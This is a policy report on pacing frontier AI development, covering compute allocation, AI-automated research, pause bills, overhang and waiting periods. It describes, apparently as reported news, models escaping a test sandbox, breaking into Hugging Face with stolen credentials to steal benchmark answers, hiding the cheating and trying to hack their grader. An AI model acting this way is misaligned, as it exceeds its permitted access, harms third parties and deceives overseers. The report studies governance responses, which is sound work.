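# Speed limits, liability, audits and spending disclosure as alternatives to pausing frontier AI development

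## Background: how frontier AI is built and why its pace became a policy question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that train them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, names the five largest developers in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Since 2023 some researchers and campaigners have wanted such companies to stop training stronger models, at least for a time. During 2026 other proposals gained support, much of it from the companies' own employees. These would let development continue, but with limits on its speed, outside checks, published spending figures, or a duty to pay for harm. Whether any of them could achieve what a pause would depends a good deal on how the companies build their models, and mostly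 on how they use their chips.

### What a developer does with its compute

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers. During training, which often takes months, computers adjust those numbers until the model produces useful text, code or other output. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Both need compute, the processing power of specialised AI chips, which the industry usually measures in chip-hours. The same chips can be used for either, so every developer has to decide how to divide them between training and inference.

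Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs behind released models. The rest went to trial runs at different scales, basic research, and synthetic data, which models generate for training other models. The estimate covers one company in one year, and companies rarely disclose the split. If other developers divide their spending similarly, a rule aimed only at big training runs would miss most of the work that makes models better.

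*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a fuller breakdown of how AI companies use compute. It separates external inference, which serves customers, from internal inference, which the company runs for its own purposes, such as coding agents and evaluations. Some compute goes to classifiers that check customer traffic for misuse, and some sits idle because chips are new, broken or in reserve. In the paper's hypothetical example, capabilities research takes 64% of total compute, serving customers 19%, misuse classifiers 4%, other research 4% and idle chips 7%.

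Capability research makes models more capable, and includes experiments, data generation and training. Safety research is meant to make models controllable, secure and well behaved without making them more capable. The line between the two is hard to draw. Larsen and Dean count anything that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety, and they acknowledge many edge cases. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, goes further, saying that most research will probably mix the two and that a regulator will know less about it than the company does. This is a problem for any rule that treats the two kinds of research differently.

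### AI that does part of the research

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Until recently, people did all of this research, with computers as tools. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. In 2026, companies began to publish internal figures.

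The most detailed account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. It separates engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

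The evidence on research is more uneven. Asked to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In a more open-ended trial, Anthropic had a team of agents study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

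The models looked weakest at judging what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models for a better next step. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, with another copy of Claude as the judge. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Owen and Bye (2026) found evidence of the same weakness in an outside test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The test covered only one technique, in October 2026, and newer models have come out since.

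The companies disagree about how much all this speeds up AI progress as a whole, and Google DeepMind's own statements seem inconsistent. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic staff, the median estimate was that AI raised their output to about four times what it would be unassisted. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower and calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of productivity. By September its chief executive was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors. Google DeepMind reported in October, according to Decrypt, that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. On November 29, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing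 capabilities, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Some of this disagreement may be about what each company is measuring. Anthropic itself points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes that speed up only in part. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

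$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times faster. Suppose writing code is half the job and AI makes it eight times quicker. The whole job then goes about 1.8 times quicker, and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips, becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic found that human review of code had already become one. So a company can truthfully report a flood of machine-written code and no great change in the pace of its models. The figures also come from firms with something to sell, and when Anthropic's paper appeared the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw some marketing in it, alongside a lot of sincere belief.

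The forecasts go further than the measurements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. The debate over pace is largely about what to do in case he is right.

### From "pause or not" to "how fast"

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. For three years people mostly argued about whether or not to pause.

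An accident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 did much to change it: the company's own models had broken out of a test. Nolan (2026) describes the sequence in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI was evaluating two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on a cybersecurity benchmark inside a sandbox, an environment meant to contain them. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability that gave them access to the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the benchmark's answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*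 (2026) names a second victim, Modal Labs.

OpenAI called the hack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*) and locked the prototype away. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the episode had forced the company to pause its model training, and that the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt. Several outside experts thought the models might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to halt development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm that they had.

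An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later, on July 28, with 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier companies. By early August, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was quoting a count of 1,324. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The blogger thezvi reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, which is probably why so many could sign and why OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Support varied by company.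 In one first-day tally, almost 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with about 2% of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, found the wording far too soft. He wrote that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this badly about whether it would collapse.

In September the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: the acceleration he attributed to recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face break-in. He described the agents involved as a fanatically devoted collective that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was small, but he worried that an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet's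 infrastructure. This is one executive's guess based on an accident at a rival company, though he adds that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic too.

Amodei also said he had rejected a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly act in the world, so safety researchers could have done little with extra time. He wanted one now because current models go wrong in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering a slowdown, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

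The sequel appeared on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposes legislation built on five principles:

- mandatory risk assessments
- tests and audits
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits, meant to keep AI from taking over the building of its successors entirely
- a deliberate pace for frontier AI

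Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic took some first steps alone, including a 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help improve the next one and a delay of at least six weeks to its next big training run.

### The instruments, and what "pacing" covers

Six kinds of rule are now competing for lawmakers' attention.

- A moratorium, or pause, stops a defined class of AI development until a set date or until some condition holds.
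- A speed limit caps how fast capability may advance.
- A safety gate halts a training run, internal use or a release only if the developer fails a stated safety test.
- An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, practices or models against a stated standard.
- Spending disclosure obliges a company to report how it divides its resources, compute above all, among customers, safety and capability research.
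- Liability makes a developer pay for harm its models cause, either only when it was careless (negligence) or however careful it was (strict liability).

"Pacing" overlaps with other items on this list, and people use the word loosely. The AI Futures Project uses it to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares it to flattening a curve, with development moving faster when security and institutions are keeping up and slower when they are not. He thinks a pause is a blunder if development later resumes from a worse position. He also separates pacing from safety legislation, since someone who opposes every substantive safety requirement could still want slower progress to give cyberdefenders and legislatures time to react. His case does not depend on runaway self-improvement, because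 ordinary AI-assisted research could outpace institutions that take longer to pass a bill than companies take to produce a new model.

Leicht, a policy writer, divides pacing into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, usually compute, that go into AI development. They are popular because they are easy to measure and to agree on, and Mark Zuckerberg drew attention to the idea by suggesting Meta might move compute from research to serving customers. Leicht objects that companies could game them fairly easily. Safety gates set standards that a developer must meet before continuing. Speed limits, in his sense, cap how much progress developers can make at a time. He wants all three, in sequence, with the details worked out soon. Otherwise, he expects a frightened government to use whatever blunt measure is available, such as shutting down a lab or banning new models outright.

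This report uses "speed limit" more broadly than Leicht's essay does. Here it means any rule that caps how fast capability may advance, whether through a waiting period, a cap on capability gains or a cap on research compute. Leicht would class the last of these as an input limit. His scheme has no separate category for audits, disclosure or liability, since none of them sets a pace. Audits and disclosure can show whether a company is staying within a speed limit. Liability might slow a developer down, depending on how much the developer expects to pay.

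## Moratorium proposals and the arguments for and against them

People who call for a pause on frontier AI mean different things by it. Some want companies to stop training for a few months. Others want to ban superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at almost everything, without restricting today's models. The proposals differ most on the conditions for resuming work, which seem to be the hardest part to specify.

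### The main proposals

| Proposal | What it forbids | Threshold | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training stronger models | More powerful than GPT-4 | The labs, or governments if the labs refuse | At least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | None | Nobody named | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in |
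| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | 10^24 operations of training compute | A coalition led by the US and China | Development can go on without catastrophic risk |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026: the pause | Work on advanced AI | 10^25 operations | A new federal department | The department has its staff and its rules |
| Sanders–Casar bill: the ban | Superintelligence, and systems with "precursor" traits | Defined by what a system can do | The same department | Nothing; it is permanent |

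The letter, which Senator Bernie Sanders's staff later quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), called for a "public and verifiable" pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4, but no major lab paused. The threshold was hard to apply even in 2023, because OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 took and outsiders could only estimate it.

Three weeks after the letter, its organisers set a much stricter condition for resuming. Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) would continue the pause until labs have protocols to ensure that their systems are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody could have been confident of meeting that standard in six months. The institute also wanted governments to act whether or not the labs stopped. Independent auditors would have to certify general-purpose models before release. Access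 to large amounts of compute would depend on a risk assessment, and chips would carry firmware that alerts regulators to unauthorised training runs. Developers would be strictly liable for harm, and a victim could sometimes claim the full amount from either the developer or the company that deployed the model. Audits and liability, which some people now propose instead of a pause, were therefore among the pause campaign's own proposals in 2023.

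The 2025 statement, which Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, is simpler. It needs no compute threshold because it concerns a kind of system that doesn't exist yet, and companies could keep improving their current models under it. That probably made it easier to sign. It doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how close to superintelligence a company could come before breaking the rule.

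Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and have inspectors monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring, and outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

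The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, is the only one of these proposals drafted as a US law. Its pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly twice that many, so the pause would cover models trained with far less compute than today's frontier models. Companies could resume once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules, but they would need a federal charter. They would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

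The permanent half of the bill is more problematic. It defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A few weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a two-page summary by Sanders and Casar, used a broader definition that also covered systems that "match" people across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The change matters because some people would argue that current models already match humans.

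In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points to a bigger problem. The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In their own press release, the sponsors described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". If courts accepted that description, the leading models would already be illegal and would stay illegal after the temporary pause ended. The department could supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but it is hard to see how a company would remove this one without making its model much worse at programming. Anyone who breaks the rules, whether recklessly or on purpose, could face criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison, and the sponsors promise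 a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

As a stopgap, the AI Futures Project has suggested requiring companies to use all their compute for external inference, which means running models for customers. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company, nearly two thirds of all compute would have to move from capability research to serving customers. The company would keep its revenue, and customers could still use its models. Safety research would also lose its compute unless the rule exempted it, and an exemption would require someone to decide what counts as safety research.

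### The case for being able to stop

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) makes the basic argument for restraint. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes here for himself. He thinks that building advanced AI safely depends on making each new level of capability safe, measuring how much risk the next step carries, and being able to hold back when the risk is too high. Making each level safe takes time. AI systems may do most of the safety research in future, which Carlsmith thinks would help a great deal, but they would need time too. If developers reach the next level before anyone knows how to control it, and the mistake is fatal, nobody can correct it. He thinks critics often avoid this point. He describes accepting that survival might require slowing down, and still refusing to slow down, as adopting a plan "to die" in that case.

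This argument is conditional. It includes no estimate of how likely the bad case is, so someone who thinks the chance is negligible can accept every step and still continue development. Carlsmith's main conclusion is therefore modest. He finds the case strongest for "building the brakes", meaning that governments and companies should gain the ability to stop in case they later get stronger evidence that they need to. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 asked for much the same thing.

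The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill think there is now evidence to justify a ban on artificial superintelligence. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relies heavily on the break-in at Hugging Face, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. Sanders's office also accuses OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic of failing to back up their earlier promises to halt if their safeguards fell behind.

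The incident is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its models and not notice for days. It is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, since the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and did little damage. How strongly it supports a halt depends on how soon one expects the same behaviour in much more capable systems, and on whether researchers would learn to prevent it during the halt.

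### What anyone would do with the time

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, changed his mind on the second of those questions. He compares studying the risks of advanced AI on the models of 2023 to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, but he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He also thinks the public needs time to deliberate about how society uses AI, and that reason would hold even if the technical work went badly.

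Amodei still rejects a full stop, but his point about useful specimens applies to a pause as well. A laboratory that trained no new models for a year could spend that time studying the ones it had. His objection to a pause must therefore rest on other grounds, such as its feasibility or its drawbacks.

Researchers can learn only so much from any one generation of models, though. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) builds this limit into a model of when to launch superintelligence. He assumes that safety work goes at a moderate speed until the dangerous system exists, then speeds up sharply for some weeks or months because researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. The work stays fast for perhaps another year, until the easy discoveries run out. On these assumptions the best time to pause is late, so Bostrom would have developers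 move quickly until the system exists and then wait before full deployment, often for months or a few years. Pausing too early also carries a political risk, because people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse the next one.

This advice depends on a gap between having a system and deploying it. The July break-in happened in that gap, since one of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI was still testing. If a system can do serious harm during testing, reaching the threshold is itself part of the danger. A plan to go fast and stop just in time needs someone to recognise the right moment and the developer to be able to stop then, so Carlsmith's brakes would have to exist beforehand.

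### The cost of delay

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposed the Sanders–Casar bill on the day its sponsors announced it. The foundation's president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake", arguing that more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). Casar responds that the bill would not pause all AI, and he expects medical breakthroughs from the AI development it would still allow. Neither estimates how much benefit would be lost.

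Bostrom does. About 170,000 people die every day, from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks a superintelligence that people could control might prevent most of those deaths. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding on risky surgery. Suppose the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

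$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result leans heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would fall to a third.

Choosing between now and never is a poor model of a pause, and Bostrom goes on to a better one, in which safety research lowers the risk while people wait. Let *P(t)* be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens at time *t*, *m₀* the yearly death rate before the launch, and *m₁* the much lower rate after a success. In the simplest case waiting stops being worthwhile when

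$$-P'(t) = m_0\,(1-P(t)) - m_1.$$

The left side is how fast the risk is falling, and the right side is roughly the share of people who die each year but would have lived if the launch had already succeeded. As long as the left side is larger, waiting another month saves more expected life than it loses.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the resulting delays for a range of assumptions. Some of them, without any discounting of the future, are these:

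| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Each year's fall in risk is a proportion of the risk that remains. Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress also keeps the wait short because the work is soon done. These delays are fairly long for a paper with a reputation for favouring speed. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects it to fall by a tenth each year should want to wait longer than the six months in the 2023 letter.

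The waits Bostrom calculates may also be too short. He assumes that everyone has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%. But 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Most people will not die for decades, so a brief delay does them little harm. Using 0.75% in the formula, and keeping a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, lengthens the wait from eight months to about eleven years. This is somewhat too long, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged. Still, the simple version overstates the share of people who would die during a short pause by a factor of about three.

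The choice of whom to count matters even more. Bostrom considers only people who exist now and leaves future generations for later work. If they count too, extinction becomes far worse than any delay, and he cites his 2003 paper on how even very long delays can then be justified. The result also depends on how much future years of life are discounted. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, launching at once is best in the basic model. With a 3% discount rate, it is best never to launch, because the centuries to be gained weigh much less against the danger of dying soon. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, launching at once is best again.

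Bostrom warns that none of this implies a particular policy. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, nevertheless read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally want AI sooner than younger people do, because they are more likely to die before any cure arrives.

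Both sides of the calculation also assume that a pause delays superintelligence by the length of the pause, which may well be wrong.

### Overhang

Overhang is the stock of unused chips or research ideas that builds up during a slowdown and allows a jump when it ends. Suppose, for illustration, that each year the compute available for a developer's largest training run doubles and better methods double what each unit of compute achieves, so the largest run becomes four times as effective. Now suppose a government bans large training runs for two years and then lifts the ban.

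| What keeps growing during the ban | First run afterwards, compared with the last one before | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 16 times as effective | Almost none |
| Only one of them | 4 times | One year |
| Neither | The same | Two years |

Without a ban, the developer would have trained a fourfold model after one year and a sixteenfold one after two. In the top row, the developer reaches about the same point at about the same time but skips the fourfold model, so safety researchers never examine that model and nobody has a chance to adapt to it. This could leave everyone worse off than steady progress would have, and Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause can backfire. In his extreme case, a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on ordinary consumer hardware, when no government can control them. Carlsmith also worries about a society facing several years of built-up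 progress all at once.

The estimate in the top row is probably too pessimistic about a long ban. Investors would pay for fewer chips if their largest use were illegal, and methods would improve more slowly without large experiments to test them. During a short ban, chip purchases and progress on methods would continue much as before, because developers order chips well in advance and most of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 went to work other than final training runs.

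A government could also reduce the overhang by freezing the stock of chips. In March 2026, Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would do part of this by stopping the construction of new data centres. By itself, the bill would let companies train whatever they liked on the chips they already had. Combined with a ban on large training runs, it would move the example from the top row towards the middle one. Reaching the bottom row would also require stopping research into better methods, as the draft treaty tries to do.

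The AI Futures Project's stopgap has the same weakness as a ban on training alone. Chips that serve customers can go back to research on the day the rule ends, and the extra revenue might pay for more chips. But the stopgap doesn't leave expensive hardware idle, so companies would presumably resist it less.

A regulator could also lift limits gradually after the ban, by permitting training runs of four times the original size in the first year and sixteen times in the second. That rule would be a speed limit, which raises the question of why the regulator should not adopt one from the start.

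### Getting out of a pause

A pause with a fixed end date can expire before anyone has learned enough. If the pause lasts until developers meet a condition, someone has to decide when they have met it, and that person may have reasons to refuse indefinitely or approve too soon.

The data centre moratorium could outlast its purpose. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, it would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium". If Congress passed a thorough safety law without that provision, the building ban would stay. The Sanders–Casar pause has looser conditions for ending. Congress could prolong it for years by refusing to fund the new department, while an administration that disliked the pause could end it early by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak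 rules.

Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Some advocates of a ban may not mind a very long wait. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, propose a treaty with no end date, although they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it looks safe enough. Green-lighting is much harder between countries. An international body that approved new models would have to examine them, and he doubts it could do that without sharing algorithms and other secrets among governments that don't trust each other. Such a body might also concentrate AI development, and the power that comes with it, in very few hands. Negotiators could agree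 to a halt now and decide about restarting later. But if some development continues despite the halt, Carlsmith thinks they would face that decision quite soon, under more pressure and with less time to design a good answer.

A moratorium postpones the difficult judgements that other rules require, because an institution must eventually decide whether a proposed system is safe enough to build. A pause gives people time to set up that institution, provided they use it to do so.

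### Whether inspectors could check it

Supporters often present a pause as the simplest rule to verify, and for large training runs this argument has some merit. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute argued that compute is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms. The most advanced models needed thousands of specialised chips running for months, and only a few firms made those chips. Carlsmith regards the same supply chain as a significant source of leverage. An inspector checking whether a run passed 10^25 operations does not have to judge whether the researchers meant it for safety or for capability, whereas several of the alternatives to a pause require that judgement.

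However, a threshold set in operations goes out of date. Suppose again that better methods double what each unit of compute achieves every year. After a little over three years, a model that used to take 10^25 operations would take only 10^24, and the rule would no longer cover it. Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improved, but they would then have to watch more and smaller clusters, eventually including those owned by universities and ordinary firms. Carlsmith argues more generally that any compute that escapes a ban becomes more potent as algorithms advance, and that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor or prevent than access to chips. He thinks this could limit how long a halt between distrustful countries would last.

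The draft treaty would therefore prohibit the research as well. That closes a large gap but loses the simplicity that made a pause attractive, because inspectors would have to find out what small groups of people were working on. Bostrom worries that enforcement on that scale would need a strong control apparatus and push the world in a more totalitarian direction. The milder version, which covers only large training runs, is easier to tolerate but would probably delay AI development less.

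### Whether it could happen

Opinion polls are less encouraging for a pause than they first appear. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one, surveyed 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025. It reported that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe and controllable, or wanted none ever, while only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% combines people who would accept superintelligence under the right conditions with people who never would. The survey predates the Hugging Face break-in, so opinion may have changed.

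Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov had found support of 58 to 61% with other wordings. Majority support for a pause in the abstract also doesn't mean that most people would support a particular bill that might raise prices or delay a new drug.

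Political conditions in Washington are much less favorable. According to *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where members have struggled to agree even on much milder rules. Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, which would seem likely to support it, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". President Trump told the United Nations the same week that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the US was well ahead of China.

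Company leaders have tended to support a pause on condition that others join it. Sanders's office collected several such remarks in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would back a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did. These statements commit them to little as long as nobody expects the condition to be met, but they suggest that the companies' main objection is to stopping alone while rivals, especially in China, continue. Casar has heard the same objection to a purely American pause, and his bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements.

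A failed or partial attempt at a pause could itself do harm. Bostrom lists the possibilities that work could move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, or that a national security exemption could move it into the military, where the public sees less of it. If campaigners demand a pause, do not get one, and no disaster follows, people may ignore the next warning. Carlsmith adds that an attempt could provoke a backlash without improving safety. He is fairly pessimistic about domestic restraint and more pessimistic about international agreements. Yet he thinks people are too quick to assume that politics will stay as it is. Attitudes might change dramatically once AI begins to transform the world, he argues, and governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before.

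In an interview released on November 11, 2026, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress and suggested that it might win Republican votes. Such a bill could leave most training alone and forbid only the use of AI to build better AI. But the larger bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, as Reason points out, and defining it would be most of the work of drafting a narrower bill. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. The evaluation group METR estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A ban that counted all of this as self-improvement would stop frontier development almost as completely as a moratorium. A narrower ban would have to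 specify how much of the work on its successor a model may do, and how soon after its own training it may start.

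## Waiting periods before a new model may help build the next

A waiting period is a required delay between finishing a model and using it to help build its successors. During the delay, staff can continue their research with older models and the company can keep training the next model, so the rule is far milder than a moratorium. It is also milder than a ban on self-improvement, because once the delay ends, the model may do any amount of work on its successors.

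In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested a wait of perhaps nine months. On November 30 Amodei asked for a law with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could later lengthen substantially. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026) quotes the wording of both in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. On December 7 California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would impose a waiting period on the largest developers from April 1, 2027. The bill doesn't yet set the length of the wait, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

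### From finished model to permitted use

A regulator has to say which models the rule covers. Amodei's phrase is a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", but under that wording a developer could avoid ever waiting by releasing many small upgrades. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up until they trigger another wait. The nine-month rule avoids the comparison, since every model used for AI research would have to be at least nine months old.

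SB 27 instead uses a training compute threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, at developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Lifland and colleagues consider the compute threshold one of the bill's two main flaws. Methods improve so fast that a new model just under the threshold can probably beat the older, larger models that companies could still use during a wait of several months. A company could avoid the wait by doing its research with the smaller new model.

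The waiting period also needs a starting point, and training has no obvious last day. Developers save many intermediate versions of a model and often go on adjusting it after the main training run. Under annawang's design, the waiting period starts when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights (the numbers that make it up). Any later change to the weights would produce a different hash. Under SB 27, it starts when the weights last changed. Under either rule, a company that wants to use a model soon has to stop changing its weights.

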